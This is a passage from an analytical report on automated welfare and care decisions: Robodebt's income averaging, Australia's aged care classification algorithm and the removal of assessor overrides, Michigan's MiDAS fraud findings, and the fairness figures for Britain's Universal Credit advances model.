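The department had been matching its records with tax data for years. It used to pick about 20,000 files a year with the largest differences and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer reviewed each file and contacted the recipient. If the difference remained unexplained, the officer required the employer to say more precisely what the recipient had earned and when. Officers sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the result reflected their real earnings.

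Robodebt removed officers from most cases because the expected savings depended on doing so. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. Unlike Amsterdam, the department launched its full system without properly evaluating its pilot.

Automation explains the scale better than it explains the error. In 2015 the department had run a version in which staff handled the cases manually, and they too relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for the staff of the department's successor, lists four versions of the program:

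- PAYG Manual Intervention Process (PAYG, or "pay as you go", is the Australian system of deducting tax from wages)
- Online Compliance Intervention
- Employment Income Confirmation
- Check and Update Past Income

After a public outcry, the department paused the online version in January 2017 to improve it, and the third version replaced it the next month. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. People were again involved in many cases, but the rule for cases with no answer stayed the same.

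Deanna Amato's case shows how little the extra staff could change. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), made to the Federal Court on her behalf, relies on an agreed statement of facts. In 2012 she received A$2,882.20 in Austudy, a payment for adult students. She later told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first half of that financial year and then stopped to study. In March 2018 the department averaged her café wages over the whole year and told her that she owed A$2,924.28 plus a penalty of A$291.10. The supposed overpayment was larger than the total she had been paid because the system had included a fortnight for which she received nothing.

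The department had sent its letters to an old address, and she hadn't answered its calls. In September 2018 it took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned of the debt the following January. When she complained, an officer carried out a "quality compliance check", found the extra fortnight and reduced the debt to A$2,754.82. The officer had the authority to correct the debt, but the check didn't cover the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight. In August 2019, after she had gone to court, the department used its legal powers to get records from her employer and her bank, which showed that she owed nothing.

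The department had those powers all along. It also had her own fortnightly reports, which the Commonwealth admitted excluding when it calculated the debt. Check and Update Past Income, which replaced the third version in November 2018, still used averaged tax data. According to The Conversation, a later refinement kept averaging but added "proof points" for compliance staff.

### How the burden of proof moved to recipients

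Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person owes a debt only if they received money they were not entitled to. Amato's lawyers argued that the government therefore had to establish the overpayment before demanding it back. Under Robodebt, the government inferred overpayments from averaged income, and recipients had to disprove them.

Proving past earnings was hard. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people didn't want a former employer to know that they had been on benefits. The letters included the words "You need to tell us", but they were not formal notices under the law that lets the department demand information. The department's staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so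 that people would have to respond online.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it could have foreseen that missing replies would produce a large share of the debts. Missing replies also led to many benefits being stopped in the Netherlands, but the Dutch office at least treated the papers as missing. The Australian system instead filled the gap with an income figure that nobody had reported.

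Replying didn't always help either. Some people logged on, saw the correct total for the year and confirmed it. The system didn't warn them that it would then average that total across fortnights and charge them a debt based on the result. The department treated their confirmation of yearly income as an admission about their fortnightly income. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

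To charge the penalty lawfully, the department also needed good evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. According to the Royal Commission, later internal legal advice seems to have been based on the assumption that an averaged debt was enough evidence by itself. The woman in the example would pay A$585 for failing to report earnings she never had.

### How rarely the assumption of steady income was true

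The Royal Commission also asked Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, to examine benefit data from 2010–11 to 2018–19. He summarised his findings in an article on Austaxpolicy. Among people who had earnings, less than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, as did around 5% of those on Newstart (the main unemployment payment) and Austudy, and 5 to 10% of those on parenting payments.

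More than 90% of people with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over A$200. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year, like the woman in the example. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, another 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left.

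Whiteford points out that this should have surprised nobody in government. Since 1980 Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, which makes income irregular. When he first wrote about averaging in 2017, he thought the department could not possibly be using it.

These percentages show that the assumption behind the calculation was false for at least nine in ten of the people with earnings, but they aren't error rates for the debts. Someone with an unstable income may still have been overpaid, and some variation in income doesn't affect the benefit. The money later returned doesn't measure the error either, because the government cancelled debts based wholly or partly on averaging without first working out what each person owed.

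*Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), a case study of the scheme as a failed IT project, reports that more than a million people received letters and 433,000 received debts.

### Whether a mismatch justified a debt

The department's defenders were right that governments overpay benefits, and that a mismatch between an employer's report and a person's declarations is a good reason to ask questions. Official estimates put overpayments at A$1.5 billion to A$4 billion a year, though Clarke and colleagues note that other estimates are less than a tenth of that. The older manual reviews also started from such mismatches, and there was nothing wrong with using them to select cases for review.

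Even for selection, a mismatch was a rough signal. The woman in the example has a mismatch of A$26,000 although both records are correct, because one covers the whole year and the other only the months she was on benefit. Other mismatches arose from how people had to report their earnings. A shift worker told a Senate committee, in evidence that appears on the blog barnoldlaw (2022), of never knowing in advance what the next pay would be. Centrelink, the department's benefits service, told the worker to guess the fortnight's earnings. The guesses led to a large debt, which didn't change when the worker supplied some payslips.

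The department had planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, apparently reasoning that so many must add up to a great deal of money. But officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most promising files from each of those years, and the Royal Commission thought that these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

The government's legal argument was that it used averaging only as a last resort, after people had had a chance to provide something better. It told the Ombudsman this was the best available evidence. That would be more persuasive if the department had looked for other evidence first. It had Amato's fortnightly declarations on file, which might have been false but at least covered the right fortnights, and it could have written to the café.

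The system turned an inquiry into a determination when it used the averaged figure in place of a missing answer. A mismatch that had only selected someone for questions became the basis for a debt, although the department had learned nothing new about what the person had earned in any fortnight. The department could have kept the same data matching and letters but sent each unanswered case to an officer, who had to contact the employer before raising a debt. It would have processed far fewer cases, so the savings that had persuaded ministers would have been smaller.

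The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, stated in September 2019 that averaged tax data could support a debt, but only with further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. An office could turn that condition into a sound rule, but Whiteford's data suggest that few people would meet it.

### Why the people who could have stopped it did not

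The Social Security Act bases entitlement on actual income in each fortnight. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015 the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to cabinet in March did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same, so Parliament never voted on the change.

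The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, had a good opportunity to stop the scheme when it investigated in early 2017. Social Services first gave the Ombudsman new internal advice that defended averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 warning with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In April the Ombudsman reported that the business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements" and that the system raised accurate debts from the information available to it.

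This false assurance came from an outside body, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission, quoted by Clarke and colleagues, later found that the investigation reasonably appeared to have let Human Services influence the report in its own interests. The Ombudsman's office now advises tagging each rule with its section of the Act. Doing so would have exposed the problem in 2017, because the Act allowed officials to spread income over longer periods only for specific purposes, and this wasn't one of them.

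The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that a Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services during preparation of the 2015 cabinet submission, and that a Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. The anti-corruption commission did not refer the two officials for prosecution because the evidence admissible in a criminal court was insufficient.

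Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, set debts aside because averaging could not by itself prove what someone had earned. Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging in the others, so in practice the tribunal could reverse individual debts but not change the rule that produced them. If Human Services disagreed with the tribunal, it should have asked Social Services to consider an appeal, but an appeal could have led to a ruling against the whole scheme. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

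In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the practice was unlawful, but the government never had it finalised. Two Federal Court cases in 2019 forced the government to address the question. In the first, brought by Masterton, the department recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule. It also asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion, which went against it. The government then settled the second case, brought by Amato, and agreed to a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the minister for government services announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely on that basis.

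According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, Wurth reported that Deloitte's study had also found more general failings, including a lack of proper governance, controls and risk management. The Royal Commission also doubted that the tax office had lawfully disclosed the matched data. Its recommendations include publishing business rules so that independent experts can examine them, and considering a common legal framework and an auditing body for automated decisions. Publication would probably have helped, because the flaw was easy to explain once people knew about it. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, had explained in a letter to the minister in December 2016 that averaging was inaccurate. But the government already knew about the flaw by then, so publication would have had to create enough public pressure to make it act.

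### Refunds and settlements

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on part of a class action that recipients had started in November 2019. The government then announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. About 381,000 people got back A$746 million, and the government wrote off a further A$1.751 billion. The budget package that contained Robodebt had promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's eventual cost at A$565 million, while Clarke and colleagues estimate a net cost of about A$3 billion. The difference probably comes from how the two sources counted the refunds and cancelled debts.

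The government settled the class action in November 2020 without admitting liability. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported that it covered 648,000 people. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government paid A$112 million, which covered legal costs and interest for some of them, and agreed not to pursue certain group members for invalid debts. The interest compensated people for the time they had been without their money but not for the distress of debt collection.

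Evidence from the Royal Commission led the class action's lawyers to appeal against their own settlement in September 2024, and the government agreed to a new one. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the attorney-general, Rowland, presented the new settlement as compensation for harm. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026 and set the original aside in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judgment calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". It also deals with the claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns whether officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it.

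According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, on top of the earlier A$112 million. That is an average of A$3,800 each, though some payments are fixed and others depend on individual assessment. The full settlement is worth A$548.5 million, including up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. People had to register by 6 March 2026, the deadline given in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), so payment again depended on answering a notice about events from years earlier.

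The compensation could have counted as income and reduced people's current benefits. Parliament passed an exemption on 17 September, and it received royal assent the next day, according to OPAX's parliamentary tracking page, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the payments were due before the end of 2026. In late August, Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that financed the class action had gone to the appeals court over its own share.

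## Aged care assessments in Australia: a fixed classification that assessors could not change

On 1 November 2025, the Australian government began using an algorithm to set how much funded care an older person receives at home. The algorithm uses answers from the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that a trained assessor fills in. Unlike Robodebt's rules, which raised debts from averaged income, it draws on data from thousands of past assessments. Its result is the determination itself, whereas the Dutch risk scores selected people for a check. The assessor who met the person may not change the result.

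### From answers to a funding level

The assessor enters answers about the person's mobility, memory, daily tasks and circumstances, and uses whichever of 11 clinical tests the case seems to need. According to talking points in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690* (2026), a set of internal documents released under freedom of information law, the algorithm then rates what the person can do, followed by how well their current help meets their needs. It then adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help. The result is one of eight levels of the Support at Home programme, a place in a more basic home support programme, or no ongoing support.

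A difference of one level can change a person's yearly budget by thousands of dollars. When the scheme began, budgets ranged from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a care provider's guide. Someone at level 3 got A$21,966, about A$7,700 less than someone at level 4.

A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final draft of the new Aged Care Rules* (2025) includes a points table for this. A person gets two points for needing care urgently and one each for living alone, having a cognitive impairment, being Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, being homeless or at risk of it, and having waited over six months in a small rural or remote community. Five points make the case "urgent", four make it "high", and two or three make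 it "medium".

Motor neurone disease can take away a person's ability to move and swallow within months, but the draft table has no entry for how fast a disease progresses. A woman with the disease who lives with her husband and thinks clearly would get two points for urgent need and nothing else, so her priority would be medium. The Federal Register of Legislation lists two later sets of amending rules, both from 2026, that give people with motor neurone disease priority, one of them for equipment and home modifications. Such amendments close the gap for one diagnosis at a time, after someone has noticed it.

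### How trial data became a legal rule

The department developed the classification from 22,002 assessments collected in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* says that experts used the assessment answers to score how much support someone would need. If so, the labels were expert opinions, not records of the care people turned out to need.

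At least the third layer is statistical. In an email of 19 October 2025, a departmental official described the compounding factors as regression equations. Regression finds the weights that best fit a set of past cases. In an invented example, experts recommended two more hours of care a week for people who had recently fallen than for similar people who hadn't, and three more for people with dementia. A programmer stores these weights as 2 and 3 points and puts anyone with at least 4 points in the higher of two funding levels. A man with both problems gets 5 points and the higher level. A woman who has fallen but doesn't have dementia gets 2 points and the lower level, even if she lives alone up a steep staircase and needs six more hours.

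As a prediction, her score is four hours too low, because two hours was only an average. But once the law bases her level solely on her points, the lower level becomes her correct entitlement, even if the formula stays the same.

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, officials must classify people according to criteria in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), which the aged care minister, Sam Rae, made on 23 September 2025. Section 81-10 sets the criteria for home support. According to the October email, the Rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations, so people could not use the Rules to work out their own level.

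The department told a reporter that it was not aware of any AI in aged care assessments, a reply quoted in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, which describes a possible future audit, calls the algorithm "rules-based". That fairly describes how it runs, since it applies fixed criteria to each case, but a formula with weights fitted to past cases is still a learned model after its weights are frozen.

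This arrangement also shows a weakness in defining a model as constrained if every possible score leads to a lawful outcome. Here the law allows only the outcome that the formula produces from correct answers, so the definition is met whatever the weights are and protects nobody from a bad weight. The definition is useful only where the law sets a standard independent of the formula, as social security law did when it tied benefits to actual fortnightly income.

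The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, and its report is among the released documents. It assessed whether the data were fit for building a classification, not the classification itself. The two incontinence tests and the depression test were each taken by fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, probably because few met the criteria for them. Any weight that depends on those tests is therefore based on a small part of the sample. Taylor Fry also called it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. Its opinion took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision, and its review did not cover whether the system was good enough to make that decision without a person.

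The department changed the algorithm after the trial, using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later objected that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports. Officials also acknowledged that they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm and that it had not been audited, according to Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

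### What assessors could still change

Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override (*What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic). Yet HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, found that a May 2025 guide still said assessors could accept or adjust the tool's results. The department published the new limits on 31 October 2025, the day before they took effect.

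| Recommendation | Could the assessor override the algorithm? |
|---|---|
| Short-term restorative care or end-of-life care at home | Yes |
| Transition care after hospital | Yes |
| Residential care, permanent or respite | Yes |
| A different level of ongoing home support, such as 4 instead of 3 | No |
| Ongoing home support for a First Nations person whom the result doesn't suit | No |

The software still had an override button, which prompted assessors for a reason when they used it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any outside the permitted list with the organisations that employ assessors under contract. So the Rules and the contracts, not the software, prevented assessors from changing a level.

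In law, an official called an assessment delegate makes the classification decision, but the delegate may not choose a different level either. This arrangement clearly fails the authority test, because the person formally responsible could see that a level was unsafe and still have to approve it.

An older person who disagreed with the decision could ask the department in writing for a review within 28 days of receiving it. A delegate who found an error in the assessment had 42 days to request a correction. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that in June 2026 the department also began letting assessors edit their answers after an assessment. These corrections fix wrong answers, so they don't help the woman at the top of the staircase, whose answers were right.

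### Evidence that levels were too low

Review requests rose nearly sixfold in a year. Liao, writing for the Aged Care Guide website, reports how the reviews ended:

| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Department confirmed the decision | 92 |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

The department changed 59% of the 224 decisions it ruled on. As with the Dutch objections, this isn't an error rate for the whole system. Nor do the 92 confirmed decisions show that the formula was right in those cases. Reviewers presumably have to follow the same Rules, and if so, they would confirm a level that was far too low as long as the assessor had entered the answers correctly. The reviews can reveal mistakes in the inputs but probably not in the weights.

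Evidence about the weights comes mostly from individual cases. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr described a person with motor neurone disease who asked for more support and was given less after the assessment. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have an interest in these outcomes because they receive more money for clients with higher levels, but they also see the clients every week. HelloCare (2026) quotes an assessor who resigned in protest and compared the process to "Russian roulette".

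The Ombudsman's office, which had vouched for Robodebt's business rules in 2017, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. It criticised the lack of any power to replace a clinically inappropriate result, and said public information did not adequately explain how assessment answers led to classification levels. The investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong. There is good evidence that some people got too little support and had no effective remedy, but no reliable figure for how many.

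The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, one of which covers public access to business rules and algorithms. The October 2025 email shows that the department knew independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The department published information about the algorithm almost a year later, on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

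### Whether consistency justifies removing the override

The department's main argument was that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding. It also stressed that money for aged care is limited. If assessors can raise levels freely, a person's care may depend on which assessor visits or how forcefully a relative argues. Two earlier cases partly support this concern. Staff at the Dutch student grants agency widened a disparity when they chose whom to visit, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had their own biases.

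The algorithm guarantees that identical answers produce identical levels, but two assessors may enter different answers about the same person. In the first half of the 2023 trial, so few assessors carried out the memory tests that the department had to remind them that the tests were important. An assessor who skips such a test may enter different answers from one who uses it. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the department itself has attributed wrong results to what assessors enter. If that is often the cause, the results are less consistent than the argument requires.

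Open Forum adds that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound. They may also partly cancel out, so we can't judge how unreliable the result is from the number of tests alone. Open Forum's stronger objection is that no studies show how well integrated assessments of this kind predict the services people go on to use, or how they fare. This matters because a formula applied consistently can still give too little to everyone with a certain condition.

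Minister Rae told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors*, 2026). This is true of the coded answers. But assessors also write clinical notes, which can explain why one of two people with the same coded answers is in danger. At the inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked officials what assessors are for if the algorithm ignores their qualitative input.

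The department could have pursued consistency without banning overrides. The software already recorded a reason for each override, and the department already planned to monitor them. It could have compared assessors' override rates, questioned the unusual ones and had a second clinician approve large increases. Overrides would also have shown where the formula was failing. If assessors kept raising the level for people with one disease, the department would have had reason to re-examine the weights. Supervision would have cost money, and overrides that only went up would have left less for other people on the waiting list. Those concerns justified supervising overrides, but hardly justified abolishing them before anyone had tested the final algorithm.

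### The Senate's bill and its August motion

In June 2026 the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool. According to Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, the review left out human oversight. The Senate took up that question in two separate steps.

On 2 July the Senate passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock jointly sponsored. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Labor, the governing party, voted against it. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae had promised a different form of human oversight, which the government would design over the winter. The bill also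 needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and in August it was still not law.

The second step came on 18 August, the day after the television programme *Four Corners* broadcast an investigation of the tool. The Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne moved that the government abolish the IAT, replace it with a system designed by clinicians and restore human override. The Coalition and the crossbench first voted with the Greens to suspend standing orders, the normal rules of business, so that the Senate could deal with the motion at once. The Senate then agreed to the motion without a recorded vote, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). The party claimed in its headline that the Senate had voted to "scrap" automated assessments, but a motion of this kind only calls on the government to act. The IAT remained in use and the Rules did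 not change.

Aged Care Insite quotes the motion as calling the tool "untested, structurally flawed and systematically under-assessing the care needs of older Australians". The claim that it was untested has some basis, since officials had confirmed that the algorithm in use had no live trial before its launch, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from The Nationals. The claim of systematic under-assessment goes further than the evidence, because even the Ombudsman's investigation did not establish how often the tool was wrong.

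In October the Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. In its November interim report, a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The committee linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care, and the article describes older people being hospitalised before support arrives.

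The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. How much this helps will depend on whether the reviewer may depart from the formula or only correct its inputs. The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, due to report to Parliament in the first half of 2027. The independent review could measure how often the levels are wrong by having clinicians reassess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result.

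## Human review of automated findings in Michigan and Britain

Most agencies that score people for risk promise that software may flag a case as suspicious but a person will decide it, unlike in Australia's aged care system, where delegates had to approve a result even if they thought it unsafe. For almost two years, software at Michigan's unemployment agency made many fraud findings alone, while staff had some part in others, so the agency's records allow a rough comparison of the two. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits, calls human decision-making its "ultimate safeguard".

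### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records and applied fixed logic to the mismatches. A federal appeals court ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), recounts the steps as the people suing described them:

1. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks. Anyone who had worked for part of a quarter and then claimed benefits appeared to have hidden earnings.
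2. The system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits.
3. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, or chose an answer that the logic treated as incriminating, the system found fraud.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take wages and tax refunds to collect it.

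Many of these people had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to look at the account.

Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job, and receives $300 a week in benefits for the other seven. His employer reports $7,800 for the quarter, which averages $600 a week, enough in this example to end his benefit. He never sees the questionnaire. The agency demands that he repay the $2,100 in benefits plus a penalty of $8,400, a total of $10,500 before interest.

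MiDAS made the same averaging error as Robodebt, over a shorter period. Like Robodebt, it inferred an overpayment, but it also inferred that the person had lied. Even a real overpayment would not prove that, and an unopened questionnaire is not evidence of intent.

### Error rates with and without staff

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum:

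| | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%, were wrong. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings. In both reviews, "wrong" means the fraud finding did not stand. Some of the people accused may still have received too much by mistake.

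The error rate was therefore much lower when staff were involved, though cases weren't assigned at random, and "some involvement" could mean anything from a telephone call to a keystroke. The 44% may also understate how many errors staff corrected, because it counts only the findings left after their review. If 85 of every 100 suspicions were wrong, and staff confirmed all 15 of the sound ones, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44% (12 of 27). On those assumptions, even reviewers who caught six out of seven false suspicions would have left nearly half their fraud findings wrong, because so many of the suspicions were false to begin with.

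Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million after a review. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people whose property the state had taken without due process could seek damages under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

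### Britain's model for advance payments

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first regular payment. DWP scores these requests with a learned model. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and sends high-risk requests to an official, who approves or declines them before any money is paid.

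The official sees no risk rating and doesn't know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in control cases, so a file the official reviews may not have a high score. This is better than the Dutch arrangement, where officials could not see the scores but knew they were high. The size of the improvement depends on the proportion of control cases, since officials who seldom see one will soon learn that the other files have high scores. If the official refuses an applicant, the applicant can appeal or ask again, and the Universal Credit claim does not automatically end.

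Before the model, DWP required every applicant to attend an interview before it paid an advance, so for most people the model's introduction removed a check. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, reports a median delay of one day for referred requests that an official approves, and no delay for requests that no fraud control picks out. The median doesn't show how long the longest waits are. Delays used to be worse, when DWP routinely suspended flagged claims. Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told MPs that the department had ended this practice after complaints, according to the news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

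The model's direct benefits look small. Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that over three years officials rejected around 7,000 requests the model had identified as high-risk, which saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per request. The privacy group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the model profiles around a million people a year. DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, but its permanent secretary told MPs that the wider set of controls had prevented far more than the model did directly. DWP did not tell Trendall whether the savings had covered the model's cost.

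### What the fairness figures measure

DWP's assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025 and compares groups on how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely a referral was to be "correct", which DWP defines as an official refusing the payment. The tables give only ratios between groups, so the last column below adds an invented baseline to show what the ratios mean for people with valid requests. It assumes that in each comparison group the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests, and that officials refuse 20 of those and pay the other 80 after checking them.

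| Group, and comparison group | Referral ratio | Ratio of refusals among referrals | Checked and then paid, per 10,000 (comparison group: 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 127 |
| Aged 45–54, compared with 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 112 |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 248 |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 183 |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 79 |
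| Reported an illness, compared with no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 33 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but officials were much less likely to refuse them. The referral ratio for people over 65 was 49, though they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as the department expected for the older groups, and promised to retrain it.

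DWP treats it as a good sign when both ratios move in the same direction, but this is a poor test. Couples pass because the model referred them somewhat less often and officials refused far fewer of those it referred. Yet a couple's referral was only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal as a single person's. With the invented baseline, couples face almost as many needless checks as single claimants (79 against 80), even though officials refuse far fewer of their requests (four against 20). People who reported an illness also pass, though they at least had fewer checks overall.

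For non-UK nationals, the refusal ratio of 0.97 is not significantly different from parity, which is some evidence that the model was not simply sending officials weaker cases about foreigners. Non-UK nationals still faced more than twice as many checks per head. The refusal ratio also depends on officials having decided correctly. If they refused valid requests from foreign applicants because some documents were harder to obtain, those refusals would count as correct referrals and make the model look fairer. DWP trains the model on the outcomes of past requests, so the wrong refusals could also become training labels.

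DWP measured only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the questions about others, such as ethnicity and disability. Amnesty International, which Trendall quotes, argued that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis found disparities related to disability and marital status. DWP sent MPs an effectiveness assessment of the model in July 2026, so the 2024–25 ratios may not describe the version now in use.

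The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted, partly on the basis of classified material, that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. It concluded that EU citizens covered by the withdrawal agreements faced no increased risk of disadvantage. But a model that leaves out nationality can still produce a referral ratio of 2.27 through proxies. The IMA's conclusion could still be right if EU citizens fare better than other foreigners, or if an extra check and a day's wait don't count as a disadvantage, but the IMA argues neither point in its published decision.

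### Two statements about who selects claims

On 9 October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), stated that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures.

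Four weeks later, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to select existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

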